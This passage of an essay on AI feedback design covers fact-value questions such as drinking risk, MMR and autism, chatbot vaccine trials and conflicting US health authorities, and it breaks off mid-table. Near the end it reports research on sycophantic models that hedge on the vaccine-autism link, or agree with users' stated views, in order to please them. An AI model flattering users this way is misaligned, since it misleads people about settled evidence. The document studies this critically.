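Independent human rights bodies can disagree. In 2014 the European Court of Human Rights upheld France's ban on covering the face in public, which mainly affected Muslim women who wore full veils. In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee found that the same ban had violated the rights of two women. Both bodies apply treaties that build on the Universal Declaration. A developer can rely on the floor where such bodies agree, as they do in rejecting claims of racial inferiority. In disputed cases, it should publish its decision with reasons and allow appeals to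 someone whom neither the developer nor the panel appointed.

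## Questions that mix fact and value

Many questions mix fact and value, so a developer cannot sort them all into factual questions for experts and value questions for a panel. If pharmacists decide whether the grandmother's tea is safe, they will also be deciding how much risk a family should accept, which pharmacology does not teach. If a panel decides, it will be voting on whether the tea harms children. Splitting the question into parts helps, but it takes care, because deciding that there is enough evidence for a factual claim also involves a value judgement.

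### How much evidence is enough

Evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. In his example, people reasonably want much stronger evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false claim or rejecting a true one "inductive risk", a term that Henschen, in *How Strong Is the Argument From Inductive Risk*, traces to Carl Hempel.

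Decision theory turns Rudner's point into arithmetic. Let *p* be the probability that the tea can cause a serious reaction in young children. If a chatbot warns against a harmless tea, families give up a remedy they value, and this false alarm has a cost *F*. If it fails to warn about a harmful tea, children suffer, and this miss has a cost *M*. On average, warning costs (1 − *p*) × *F* and not warning costs *p* × *M*. Warning is the better choice when its average cost is lower, which means when

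*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

Suppose two panels accept the pharmacists' estimate that *p* is 0.3, but weigh the two mistakes differently.

| | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Threshold | Average cost of warning | Average cost of not warning | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel A | 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Warn |
| Panel B | 9 | 1 | 0.9 | 6.3 | 0.3 | Don't warn |

Neither panel has made a mistake that a pharmacist could correct, but new evidence could still end their dispute. If later studies raised the probability above 0.9, both panels would warn, and if it fell below 0.1, neither would. Their values affect the verdict only when the probability is between those thresholds. This is why the dose on the packet seems purely factual. Anyone can read it, so the probability of getting it right is above any threshold a sensible person would set.

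The consequences of a mistake should change only the threshold. A mother who loves the tea may want strong evidence before she gives it up, but her love of it doesn't justify lowering the estimate from 0.3 to 0.2. González Barman and colleagues cite inductive risk as a reason to think that ethical and factual considerations are usually intertwined. The arithmetic supports their view for uncertain claims, but it doesn't justify letting a panel influence answers that the evidence has settled.

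### Jeffrey's reply

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey thought Rudner had misunderstood what scientists should do. In *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), he argued that they should estimate the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave the decision to whoever has to act.

His main reason was that one hypothesis can matter to many decisions. A laboratory might find it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That probability could be high enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but too low to justify vaccinating children. The hypothesis does not specify who will receive the vaccine, so the laboratory cannot know which threshold to apply. The problem is worse for general scientific laws, because people use them in countless decisions with different stakes.

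On this view, a chatbot should tell a parent that there is a 30% chance the tea can cause a serious reaction, and let the parent decide. How much the parent gives up by avoiding the tea can depend on whether they have other remedies. Jeffrey's advice is easier to follow with a chatbot than with a printed leaflet, because a chatbot can ask what the user is deciding and explain the numbers.

Rudner had already answered a version of this proposal, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 30% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 30%, which still requires a value judgement. This is not very convincing, since people can be 30% confident of something without first accepting a claim about their confidence. But a developer still has to decide whether the studies justify printing "30%" or only "somewhere between 10% and 60%".

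Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, gives a better reason for doubting that experts can supply probabilities free of values. She argues that the risk of error already matters when scientists choose methods, describe their data and interpret them. Her examples come from research on dioxins, which are toxic industrial by-products. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers in different years disagreed about how many showed cancer. Counting the borderline slides as cancer risks exaggerating the danger, while leaving them out risks understating it. Either choice will affect any probability later calculated from the counts.

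A chatbot also has to put the evidence into words. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion for people who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to report their results. Van Bouwel, in *Questioning the ideal of value neutrality*, discusses Kevin Elliott's list of the points where values enter research, which includes choosing terms and deciding what to leave out. If a medicine has dozens of rare side effects and a model mentions only three, it has treated the others as too unlikely or too mild to matter to this user.

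Sometimes users need an instruction rather than a probability. Someone who has just taken twice the daily limit of paracetamol, for example, needs to be told to get medical help immediately. The developer has to decide in advance how dangerous a situation must look before the model gives instructions instead of listing risks. That decision applies to millions of conversations, so no individual user can make it.

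Jeffrey's advice is therefore a good default when reliable numbers exist and the user has time to think. A developer who follows it makes fewer value judgements for other people, but still has to choose which risks to mention, how to describe them and when to give a direct warning.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Some questions contain a value judgement in their wording. Philosophers use "thick terms" for words that both describe and evaluate, such as "safe", "healthy" and "violent". When a council calls a playground safe, it describes how often children get hurt there and judges that this is acceptable. Doctors can measure a deaf woman's hearing, but that doesn't settle whether she is fully healthy, and many deaf people who use sign language don't consider deafness an illness. Researchers who count violent incidents in homes have to decide whether to include threats, broken furniture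 and smacking a child.

Researchers could replace the thick term with a measurement, such as reporting the number of smacks without mentioning violence. This makes a study clearer, but it does not answer someone who asks whether their home is violent. Researchers also need some idea of what is bad about violence to decide what to measure.

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a claim mixed if it states a causal or statistical relation and the definition of at least one of its variables rests on a value judgement. An example is the claim that long commutes reduce well-being. Evidence can show this claim to be false, but only after researchers decide whether well-being means feeling happy, being satisfied with one's life or something else. Commuting might reduce one of these and leave another unchanged.

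Alexandrova thinks scientists can keep making mixed claims, but she asks them to state the value assumptions openly and check whether people disagree about them. If they do, she wants those affected to help choose the assumptions. She and Mark Fabian later worked on a measure of "thriving" with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, and people who had experienced financial hardship helped define it. Van Bouwel cites their research when he argues that the influence of values on science is sometimes beneficial.

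This gives laypeople a clear role in a partly factual question. They help decide what researchers should measure, and the measurements determine the result. People could misuse this method by picking a definition that produces the result they want. A cereal company, for example, would probably prefer a definition of "healthy" that ignores sugar. Settling the definition before anyone sees the results would prevent some of this, and so would asking people with no financial stake in the result.

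### Whether people and models can sort claims

To divide questions this way, someone has to recognise which claims are factual. The Pew Research Center tested this in *Distinguishing Between Factual and Opinion Statements in the News* (2018), a survey of 5,035 American adults. Participants labelled five factual statements and five opinions. They were supposed to call a statement factual if evidence could prove or disprove it, even if they thought it was false. Only 26% labelled all five factual statements correctly, and 35% did so for all five opinions. Republicans and Democrats were both more likely to call a statement factual when it suited their side.

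The scored statements were the easy cases. Pew also included two borderline statements, one about whether voter fraud had undermined election results, but did not score them because they had no clearly correct label. A developer who asked untrained annotators to sort questions into fact and value could expect many errors, some politically slanted, with more errors on the mixed questions where sorting matters most.

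Leaving the factual part to a model also has a risk. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) tested language models as fact-checkers in several languages and found that they made more errors on claims presented as facts than on claims presented as opinions. The models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B, are now old, and the test measured whether they judged claims correctly, not whether they could tell factual claims from opinions.

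A developer could instead train a model to predict where annotators will disagree, and send those items to a larger or more varied panel. Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, tried this with 9,324 arguments on controversial subjects. Annotators had marked which values, such as achievement or personal security, lay behind each argument. The researchers used four annotators' labels for eight values.

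The researchers measured success with the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's flags that are correct with the share of relevant cases it finds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing scored 0.51. Predicting each annotator's labels and then comparing the predictions scored at most 0.36, while training a model to predict disagreement directly scored up to 0.80. But that model did worst on the values annotators disagreed about most often. All four annotators also had a Western background.

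Even a perfect predictor of disagreement would be bad at separating questions of fact from questions of value. Raters can disagree about a drug interaction because some of them do not know the answer. They can also all call the tea safe because they tolerate the same level of risk, and the predictor would then miss the value judgement. Predicted disagreement is a reason to look at a question more closely, but a person still has to work out what the disagreement is about.

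### Truthfulness training and political lean

Even if a developer sorts every question correctly and trains a reward model only on uncontroversial facts, the training might still affect how the model handles questions of value. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models to score true statements higher than false ones. They used four datasets, covering science questions, facts from Wikipedia, common misconceptions and other hard questions, and obvious everyday facts, and trained Pythia models of three sizes on each.

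The researchers then gave these models 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. In 11 of the 12 combinations of data and model size, the models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and larger models usually leaned further left. The lean was strong on climate, energy and labour unions, but weak or reversed on taxes and the death penalty.

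Fulay and colleagues found political content in about 2% of one training dataset and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. They also checked whether false statements and right-leaning statements shared stylistic features, such as more frequent use of "not". A simple model that could learn only short word patterns reproduced the political lean on the everyday facts but not on the other three datasets. Most of the lean remained unexplained.

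A left-leaning statement about climate change may contain more accurate science than its right-leaning counterpart, but science questions cannot show that people should support labour unions. In addition, GPT-3.5 wrote the statements and may have made one side's views sound more reasonable. It would therefore be a mistake to conclude that the facts favour the left.

Later research suggests that the lean could come from the model's initial training. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, a Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variations of "Love" and a Llama-based one to variations of "Freedom", although the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The researchers found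 similar differences in the underlying language models. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that models' political behaviour correlates strongly with their training data. Fulay and colleagues used only one family of models for their truthfulness training, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the facts from what the models had already learned.

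The effects of training can also spread through associations between words. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a model chose "right" over "left" as a literal direction 44.5% of the time before further training. It did so 36–38% of the time after training on left-leaning material and 47–49% after training on right-leaning material. Training on scientific facts might similarly shift a model's political judgements if their wording resembles how one side tends to write, though this is only a guess.

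It is also uncertain how much such a lean affects a model's decisions. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) analysed 88,110 responses from 11 models and found that measures of political bias were often unstable, although models trained to follow instructions generally leaned further left. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave 66 models a Swiss political questionnaire, and their answers agreed more with left-wing members of parliament than with right-wing ones. But when he asked nine leading models to vote on 48 real Swiss referenda, their questionnaire answers did not predict their votes. Two models voted no on 83–94% of the proposals, rejecting progressive and conservative ones at similar rates.

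A developer should therefore test a model's answers on questions of value after training it on facts. If the answers lean to one side, training the model on false statements that favour the other side would only make it less accurate. A better fix would be to find and correct the political claims that the model wrongly treats as established facts.

### Dividing a question into claims

Coyne's separate pipelines divide the judging of an answer by qualities such as accuracy and tone. A mixed question also needs a division by claim. A developer could proceed as follows:

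1. List the claims an answer would make, including those hidden in words such as "safe".
2. For each claim, ask whether people who agreed on all the evidence could still disagree about it. If they could not, experts judge the claim, and anyone may send them an objection that they have to answer.
3. If people could still disagree and the choice affects others besides the user, the people affected help to choose the definition or the acceptable level of risk.
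4. If the consequences fall mainly on the user, the model explains the trade-off and leaves the choice to the user.
5. Experts and affected people read the complete answer before it becomes a model for training.

The last step is necessary because, even if the experts' estimate and the panel's risk limit are both correct, a developer that combined them by formula might issue warnings that the panel would reject on reading them. The experiment by Balagopalan and colleagues suggests this could happen.

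The procedure would be too slow to use on every question, but developers could use it to write rubrics for common types of question. They could also skip the third step when the evidence for a claim exceeds every panel member's threshold, because the panel's values would not change the verdict.

### Is moderate drinking safe?

A user who asks this question is asking about several things at once.

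| Part of the question | Who decides |
|---|---|
| How much does a given amount of alcohol change the risk of disease, injury and death? | Experts |
| How much alcohol counts as "moderate"? | Experts and affected people, with the amount stated in the answer |
| How much added risk is compatible with calling something "safe"? | Affected people, for a default that the answer explains |
| What should people do when their drinking endangers someone else? | Affected people, within the law |
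| Is the pleasure of a drink worth the risk to the drinker? | The user |

The Global Burden of Disease project estimated in *The Lancet* in 2018 that 914 of every 100,000 people who do not drink develop one of 23 alcohol-related health problems in a year. The figure was 918 for people who have one drink a day, four more than for non-drinkers, and 977 for those who have two. The researchers concluded that the safest level of drinking is none. Without disputing the numbers, the statistician David Spiegelhalter replied that there is no safe level of driving either, but nobody tells people to stop driving. Calling any added risk "not safe" is a value judgement, and most people do not apply so strict a standard to the rest of their lives.

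Experts still disagree about whether light or moderate drinking lowers the risk of death. In December 2024 a committee of the US National Academies concluded, with moderate certainty, that moderate drinkers have a lower overall death rate than people who never drink, though it also found a higher risk of breast cancer. In 2023 Zhao, Stockwell and colleagues combined 107 studies and found no significant reduction in deaths among light drinkers after adjusting for weaknesses in the research. One weakness is that some people stop drinking because they are ill, which makes non-drinkers look less healthy. A panel's vote would not help resolve this disagreement, so the model should report it and say that any benefit is uncertain.

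The recommended limit on drinking depends on how much risk people will accept. In its 2023 guidance, the Canadian Centre on Substance Use and Addiction calculated from a single model of the evidence that a 1 in 1,000 risk of premature death from alcohol corresponds to about two drinks a week, and a 1 in 100 risk to about six. Definitions of "moderate" drinking also vary. American dietary guidelines for 2020–2025 allowed men up to two drinks a day, or 14 a week, which the Canadian guidance would put well inside its highest risk category.

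People recovering from addiction, relatives of heavy drinkers and people who drink a little with meals could help to set the default meaning of "safe", because they would notice different mistakes. Someone in recovery might object that an answer that reassures most readers could encourage a person who cannot stop at one drink. The developer could have the model mention this without changing the figures. If the user is pregnant, the threshold for a warning should be low, because the evidence on small amounts is uncertain and failing to warn could cause a child lasting harm. The user's enjoyment cannot settle that threshold, since the child would bear much of the risk.

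A good answer would state an amount, give the added risk in plain numbers, mention the dispute about benefits, and warn against drinking before driving or during pregnancy. It would leave the user to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking, and it could ask about age, medicines and past problems with alcohol. If the user wants a one-word answer, both "yes" and "no" would mislead without the standard used to judge the risk. "Low risk for most adults at one drink a day, but not risk-free" is still short and much more accurate.

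### Who decides the division

Whoever decides which claims are factual and which are value judgments has considerable power. Medical experts might present their own caution as a finding. In 2023 the World Health Organization's European office declared that no level of alcohol consumption is safe for people's health, which combines evidence about cancer with a very strict use of "safe". Drinks companies, by contrast, would benefit if a panel treated the link between alcohol and cancer as a matter of opinion, even though the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified alcoholic drinks as a cause of cancer in humans in 1988.

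González Barman and colleagues would have a pluralistic panel write the annotators' instructions. The panel could also draft the division between fact and value, and it would need to include experts and people affected by the answers. When members disagree about whether a claim is factual, they could give everyone the same evidence, ask them to assume it is correct, and see whether they still disagree about the claim. If they now agree, the dispute was about the evidence, and experts should judge the claim. If they still disagree, the members should look for a difference in values or in what they mean by a word.

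The test can fail when people say they accept the evidence for the sake of argument but still judge by what they believe. The panel should therefore publish how it divided the question and why, and let experts and laypeople appeal to a reviewer outside the company. An expert could appeal if the panel put an established fact to a vote, and a layperson could appeal if the experts decided for everyone how much risk is acceptable.

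## Vaccines and vaccine hesitancy

A parent who asks a chatbot whether their daughter should have the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine may want to know whether it causes autism, whether it is worth a small risk of side effects, whether a school can require it, or whether to trust official advice. The first is a factual question, which researchers have answered about as well as they can answer any question of this kind. The others involve values as well as evidence. It is also harder to rely on experts about vaccines than about paracetamol, because since 2025 the US government and the country's leading medical societies have given parents conflicting advice.

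### The evidence on MMR and autism

The claim that MMR causes autism goes back to a 1998 report in *The Lancet* by Andrew Wakefield and colleagues. They described 12 children with developmental disorders and bowel symptoms, eight of whom had autism. *Vaccine Safety*, a review of common myths, points out that they did not properly compare vaccinated with unvaccinated children. Signs of autism also tend to appear around the age when children receive MMR, so many parents would notice them soon after the injection even if the vaccine had no effect. Investigators later found that Wakefield had taken money from a law office connected to children in the study, according to *Vaccine Myth-Buster*. Ten of his 12 co-authors withdrew the paper's interpretation, the journal retracted it, and Wakefield lost his licence to practise medicine.

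The parents' observations still deserved a test. If MMR caused a new form of autism in which children lose skills they had already learned, such losses should have become more common among autistic children after the vaccine was introduced. Fombonne and Chakrabarti checked this in 2001. *Does Vaccination Increase the Risk of Autism Spectrum Disorder?* lists the results: 18.4% of autistic children had lost skills in a sample from before MMR and 15.6% in a sample from after it. The difference was not statistically significant.

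Anders Hviid and colleagues published a much larger test in 2019. They followed 657,461 children born in Denmark between 1999 and 2010, of whom 6,517 received an autism diagnosis. After adjusting for other risk factors, they calculated a hazard ratio of 0.93, meaning that vaccinated children received new diagnoses at a 7% lower rate than unvaccinated children. The 95% confidence interval, 0.85 to 1.02, includes 1, so the result is consistent with no difference. The researchers also found no higher risk from the vaccine among children with an autistic sibling.

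No study can exclude effects of every size, so a standard that requires proof of zero risk would rule out every medicine. About 1% of the Danish children had a diagnosis, so even at the top of the interval, a 2% relative increase, the vaccine would account for about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children.

### What people can dispute after accepting the evidence

Some vaccine disputes are about how much risk to accept. The MMRV vaccine combines the MMR and chickenpox vaccines, which spares a toddler one injection. It also causes about one extra fever-related seizure for every 2,300 to 2,600 toddlers, compared with giving the two vaccines separately. These seizures frighten parents but rarely do lasting harm. American officials used to prefer separate injections for the first dose but let parents choose MMRV. Lee (2025) reported in *The Childhood Vaccine Schedule May Soon Change. Here's What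 to Know* that in September 2025 a federal advisory panel voted against MMRV for children under four. People who accept the same seizure figures can disagree about whether parents should still be able to choose it.

Vaccine mandates raise both factual questions and questions of value. Measles spreads so easily that about 95% of a population needs immunity to prevent outbreaks. Researchers can estimate how far a school requirement raises vaccination rates, but their estimate does not settle whether the state may keep an unvaccinated child out of school. Parents cannot be the only people with a say, because their child could infect a baby too young for the vaccine.

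Whether to trust a health agency is a mixed question too. The agency's past accuracy and financial ties are matters of fact, and Goldman's tests for choosing between experts apply to them. But a parent may also want to know whether officials care about children like hers.

### Why people hesitate

An expert working group advising the World Health Organization defined vaccine hesitancy in 2014 as delaying or refusing vaccines despite having access to vaccination services. It grouped the causes under confidence, complacency and convenience. People lack confidence if they distrust the vaccine, the people who deliver it or the motives of those who recommend it. They are complacent if they think the disease poses little danger. Convenience covers cost, distance, opening hours and whether people can understand the information they receive. Convenience fits the definition poorly, since someone who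 cannot afford a vaccine has little access to it, but the category is useful because many unvaccinated people have no objection to vaccines.

In *Vaccine Hesitancy* (2021), the philosopher Maya Goldenberg argues that many hesitant parents know the official message but doubt the institutions behind it. She criticises the popular picture of a "war on science", in which people refuse vaccines because they are ignorant, reason badly or reject expertise altogether. She thinks the parents' distrust is sometimes justified. Drug companies have hidden unfavourable results, and doctors have mistreated minorities. In 2011 the CIA used a fake hepatitis B vaccination campaign in Pakistan in its search for Osama bin Laden. Explaining again how antibodies work does not address distrust of this kind.

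Goldenberg also argues that officials often answer a different question from the one parents ask. An official explains that a vaccine is safe across a population, while a mother wants to know whether it is safe for her son, who had a seizure after his last injection. This is a good criticism of many public health messages. But ignorance can still matter, because distrust can lead people to false beliefs, which can then give them more reasons for distrust.

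### What hesitant people can add to feedback

A mother whose son had a seizure after a vaccination could improve a chatbot's factual answers. If the model states that vaccines have no serious side effects, she can object. Doctors would have to decide whether the vaccine caused her son's seizure, but they already know that some vaccines can cause fever-related seizures, so the model's answer is wrong. Experts may let such an overstatement pass because it supports a conclusion they agree with.

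Hesitant people can also show developers which concerns an answer leaves out. *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake* (Hou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) sorted 16,950 questions that parents in China had asked a chatbot about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes almost all cervical cancer. Nearly 89% of users asked about safety and side effects, and 69% asked about age and eligibility. Many also asked about cost and availability. Developers could use such a list to write rubrics that deduct points when a model responds to a question about side effects by explaining herd immunity.

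They are also good judges of wording. A parent who asks about autism and gets a warning about "misinformation" may reasonably feel accused. People whose communities have suffered medical abuse can tell whether an answer acknowledges or dismisses it.

A bad experience with a doctor can't settle whether the MMR vaccine causes autism, and neither can a majority on the annotation panel. If half the annotators believed that it did, the developer would learn that the model needs to explain the evidence well, but the model still shouldn't call the question open. The Community Notes volunteers who wrote accurately about COVID-19 vaccines did so by citing good sources. Developers should answer annotators who raise new evidence, and keep the replies to bad-faith dissent for organised campaigns that repeat refuted claims.

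### Trials of chatbots that discuss vaccines

Researchers have also run three large randomised trials to test whether talking to a chatbot makes parents more willing to vaccinate their children against HPV. Hou and colleagues ran one in Chinese schools. Sehgal, Rai and colleagues ran another online in three countries, reported in *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination* (2025). The largest is *Personalized AI Dialogues and Parents’ HPV Vaccine Intent* (October 2025).

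| Trial | Participants | Chatbot | Comparison | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou and colleagues | 2,671 parents of girls in 180 Chinese school classes | GPT-4 with a database checked by experts, available for two weeks | Usual care | After two weeks |
| Sehgal and colleagues | 1,297 parents in the US, UK and Canada | GPT-4o, for at least three minutes | Government leaflets, or nothing | After 45 days |
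| *Personalized AI Dialogues* | 7,368 Americans, some without children yet | GPT-4 Turbo, in a brief conversation | A government brochure, or a chat about something else | Straight afterwards |

In China, 7.1% of parents with access to the chatbot had their daughters vaccinated or booked an appointment within two weeks, compared with 1.8% of the others. Most of these were bookings, and only 17 girls in the chatbot group and one in the comparison group had received a dose. The chatbot group also scored 0.7 points higher on a ten-point knowledge test, after adjustment, and 49.1% of them consulted a health professional about the vaccine, compared with 17.6% of the other parents. Yet their confidence in the vaccine and their willingness to use it did not change significantly more than other parents'.

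This pattern suggests that the chatbot mainly helped parents who were already willing, perhaps by telling them where to go and whom to ask. It also gives some support to Goldenberg's view, since parents learned more without becoming more confident. However, the researchers sent the chatbot group a link every four days and the other parents nothing, so the reminders may have caused part of the effect. Families also had to pay for the vaccine themselves, and the version most of them wanted was scarce.

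Sehgal and colleagues ran a harder test, comparing chatbots with good leaflets. They told GPT-4o to encourage vaccination and gave it each parent's main reason for not vaccinating. Parents rated their likelihood of vaccinating within a year from 0 to 100, starting from an average of 27.4. The researchers reported effects as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. Compared with receiving nothing, leaflets raised intentions by 0.53, the standard chatbot by 0.48, and a version with shorter, chattier replies by 0.33. After 45 days, only the leaflets still had an effect, of 0.17. No group reported more vaccinations than parents who received nothing.

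Perhaps the chatbot was no more persuasive than a leaflet because parents mostly just read what it wrote. They typed an average of 63 words, while the standard chatbot produced 821. Parents did rate it as more empathetic than the leaflets. In an exploratory analysis, parents whose conversations contained more personalised empathy had lower intentions to vaccinate afterwards, but the chatbot may have offered more empathy to the parents who were most worried. Developers should therefore not assume that an answer parents find empathetic will also persuade them.

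The October 2025 trial found a similar result with more people. The AI conversation raised intentions to vaccinate sons by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale, and the brochure raised them by 8.0. For daughters, the gains were 7.7 and 5.5 points. Neither difference between the two methods was statistically significant. The researchers had a separate AI model check all 15,559 factual claims from the conversations, and it judged about 60 of them (0.4%) medically inaccurate.

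Many parents responded to government leaflets, which is evidence against the view that distrust explains nearly all hesitancy. But people who join paid online surveys may trust institutions more than those who refuse to take part. Longer contact may also help. *Tailoring educational interventions targeting parental vaccine hesitancy* describes a trial by Daley and colleagues of two vaccine information websites for pregnant women, one with interactive social media features. Among hesitant parents, both sites reduced concern about vaccine risks compared with usual care when the children were 12 to 15 months old.

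All three chatbot trials concerned HPV, so they show little about parents who fear that vaccines cause autism. In the two online trials, the researchers told the chatbot to persuade people. A public health service may reasonably use a chatbot that way. But whether a general-purpose chatbot should push users towards vaccination or only inform them is a question of value, and hesitant people should have a say in it.

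### How accurately chatbots answer

*Assessment of vaccine information accuracy across large language models* (Siebielec and Raciborski, 2026) tested the free versions of four chatbots in March 2026 on 90 multiple-choice questions in Polish. Gemini answered 98% correctly, DeepSeek 97%, Copilot 92% and ChatGPT 86%. The questions and answer key came from a public health website accredited by the WHO. All four chatbots chose the same wrong description of the chickenpox vaccine, so comparing their answers would not have exposed the mistake. The chatbots answered open questions correctly but vaguely, and none linked to the organisations it recommended.

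Multiple-choice questions are easier than the ones worried parents ask. In February 2025, another team tested five chatbots with prompts designed to push them towards bad advice, and marked answers down for false balance as well as errors. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* reports that the team rated half of the 250 answers somewhat or highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worse on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Developers have since replaced these models, and the prompts probably made the chatbots look worse than they are in ordinary use.

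A chatbot that answers neutral questions well might still defer to a user who believes something false. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) includes an example in which a user has read that vaccines cause autism and asks for the mechanism. In the sycophantic answer, the model mentions various theories and calls the science complex and still debated. It never directly endorses the claim, so an audit that counts only false statements could miss the problem. In the better answer, the model explains that scientists strongly reject the link and offers to discuss why.

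*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) provides general evidence that users' stated views influence models. On one benchmark, a model agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time with no special instructions and 54.8% of the time when instructed to put accuracy first. Yet users gave higher ratings for respect and satisfaction to versions that were less accurate under pressure. If developers train on such ratings from hesitant parents, they may teach the model to give the vague answer about autism.

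That benchmark covers opinions about language technology, and no published audit seems to have measured the same effect for vaccines. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) offers a suitable design. It varies whether the user expresses a correct or an incorrect belief, and counts wrong and uncertain answers separately. Uncertain answers would be especially revealing for MMR. Including users with correct beliefs also shows whether a model trained to resist pressure has started contradicting them.

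### When official bodies disagree

Siebielec and Raciborski could mark answers against one official source, but American parents have had more than one since 2025. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, normally sets the childhood vaccine schedule after hearing from an independent panel, the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP). In May 2025, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime critic of vaccines, changed the federal recommendations on COVID-19 vaccines. In June he dismissed all 17 members of ACIP and chose replacements. The American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP), the main professional society for children's doctors, published different guidance in August.

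In November the CDC rewrote its web page on autism to describe the claim that vaccines do not cause autism as not based on evidence, because studies had not ruled out a link with infant vaccines. That standard requires proof of zero risk, which no study can provide. The Danish MMR study does not cover every infant vaccine, but a separate 2025 study of 1.2 million Danish children by Hviid and colleagues found no increase in autism with greater exposure to the aluminium salts in early vaccines.

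On 5 January 2026 the CDC cut its routine childhood vaccine schedule. AJMC's *AAP Breaks With CDC, Maintains Broader 2026 Childhood and Adolescent Vaccine Schedule* (2026) reported that the AAP kept recommending vaccines against 18 diseases, compared with 11 on the CDC's list. Twelve other health organisations endorsed the AAP's schedule. The government argued that the United States had been recommending far more vaccines than comparable countries. Critics replied that the government had no new safety data and had ignored differences in how diseases affect Americans.

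A federal judge blocked the new schedule in March and suspended 13 of Kennedy's appointments to ACIP. He found that the CDC had bypassed the proper procedure and that only six panel members seemed to have meaningful expertise in vaccines, according to *US judge blocks Kennedy’s efforts to overhaul US vaccine policy* (Christensen, Howard and McPhillips, 2026). The government called ACIP "purely advisory" and appealed in May, as Techdirt's *Trump Admin Appeals ACIP Court Ruling* (2026) reported. President Trump has since signed an executive order recommending that most children get fewer vaccines and that parents and doctors space them out, according to Law360's *Trump Revives Push To Reduce Kids' Vaccine Schedule*.

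Researchers do not seem to have systematically tested how chatbots handled this split, and the available evidence is limited. In the Polish audit, all four chatbots recommended the WHO as a source in March 2026, and two still recommended the CDC. When staff at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia asked an AI tool for a six-year-old's vaccination schedule, it called the flu vaccine optional, which they counted as an error. But the CDC's January schedule had left flu vaccination to families and their doctors, so a tool that followed that schedule would have given much the same answer. Anyone auditing chatbots on American vaccine advice now has to choose which authority to mark the answers against.

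### Rules for choosing among authorities

A developer that told its model to follow the national health agency would be confusing two of Coyne's roles for feedback, authority and evidence. The rule would be simple, and an elected government has a better claim than a software company to set public policy. But while a government may have the authority to decide which vaccines it recommends or pays for, it has no authority over whether a vaccine causes autism. A model that followed the CDC on both questions would have changed its account of the autism evidence in November 2025 because officials had edited a web page.

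Counting organisations would have favoured the AAP in January 2026. But Goldman's point about independent experts implies that the twelve endorsements are weaker evidence than they look if the endorsing bodies relied on the AAP's review instead of doing their own. In *AAP childhood vaccine schedule drives debate about safety and necessity*, the Public Health Communications Collaborative, which advises health officials, recommends the simpler rule of directing people to trusted sources such as the AAP. That was sensible advice for a health department that needed a message quickly, but making it a permanent rule for a chatbot would leave nobody to catch the AAP's mistakes.

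The HPV vaccine shows why a fixed choice is risky. The AAP recommends two doses, while the CDC's January schedule recommended one. A member of the AAP's own infectious diseases committee told Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) that the evidence on one dose versus two was "still under review", and Britain moved to a single dose for most teenagers in 2023. The CDC's one-dose recommendation was therefore defensible, even though the way it changed the schedule was not.

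A better rule is to judge each body by how it reached its conclusion. Developers can check whether it reviewed the evidence systematically, had members who knew the subject, published its reasons and answered criticism. These checks resemble Longino's conditions, and the judge asked some of the same questions. By these criteria, the AAP did much better than the CDC in January 2026. Still, a careful process can produce a wrong conclusion, and a court ruling about procedure is not evidence about a vaccine's effects.

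The process test works best when applied to each claim separately. On autism, a model should report what the studies found and mention that the CDC's current wording conflicts with the scientific consensus. On schedules, countries with the same evidence can reasonably differ because they weigh costs, rare diseases and extra injections differently. Britain, for example, added chickenpox to its routine programme only in 2026. An American parent who asked about flu vaccination in January 2026 needed to know that the AAP recommended it for her child, that the CDC no longer did so routinely, that this change was not based on new safety data, and that her insurance still covered the vaccine. By late March the answer had changed again, so a developer would have to date its guidance and name someone responsible for updating it.

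## Traditional medicine and cultural health beliefs

Many traditional remedies have no official guidance. The families who have used such a remedy for generations may know it best, but a developer that asks only its users will mostly hear from people who trust it. Pharmacologists, if they are the only ones asked, may reply that nobody has studied it.

A question such as "Should I take my uncle's herbs for my blood pressure?" contains at least four smaller questions.

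| Part of the question | What would help to answer it | Whose feedback is useful |
|---|---|---|
| Does the remedy work? | Controlled trials, and laboratory research on how it acts | Pharmacologists and trial researchers, with healers describing the plant and its preparation |
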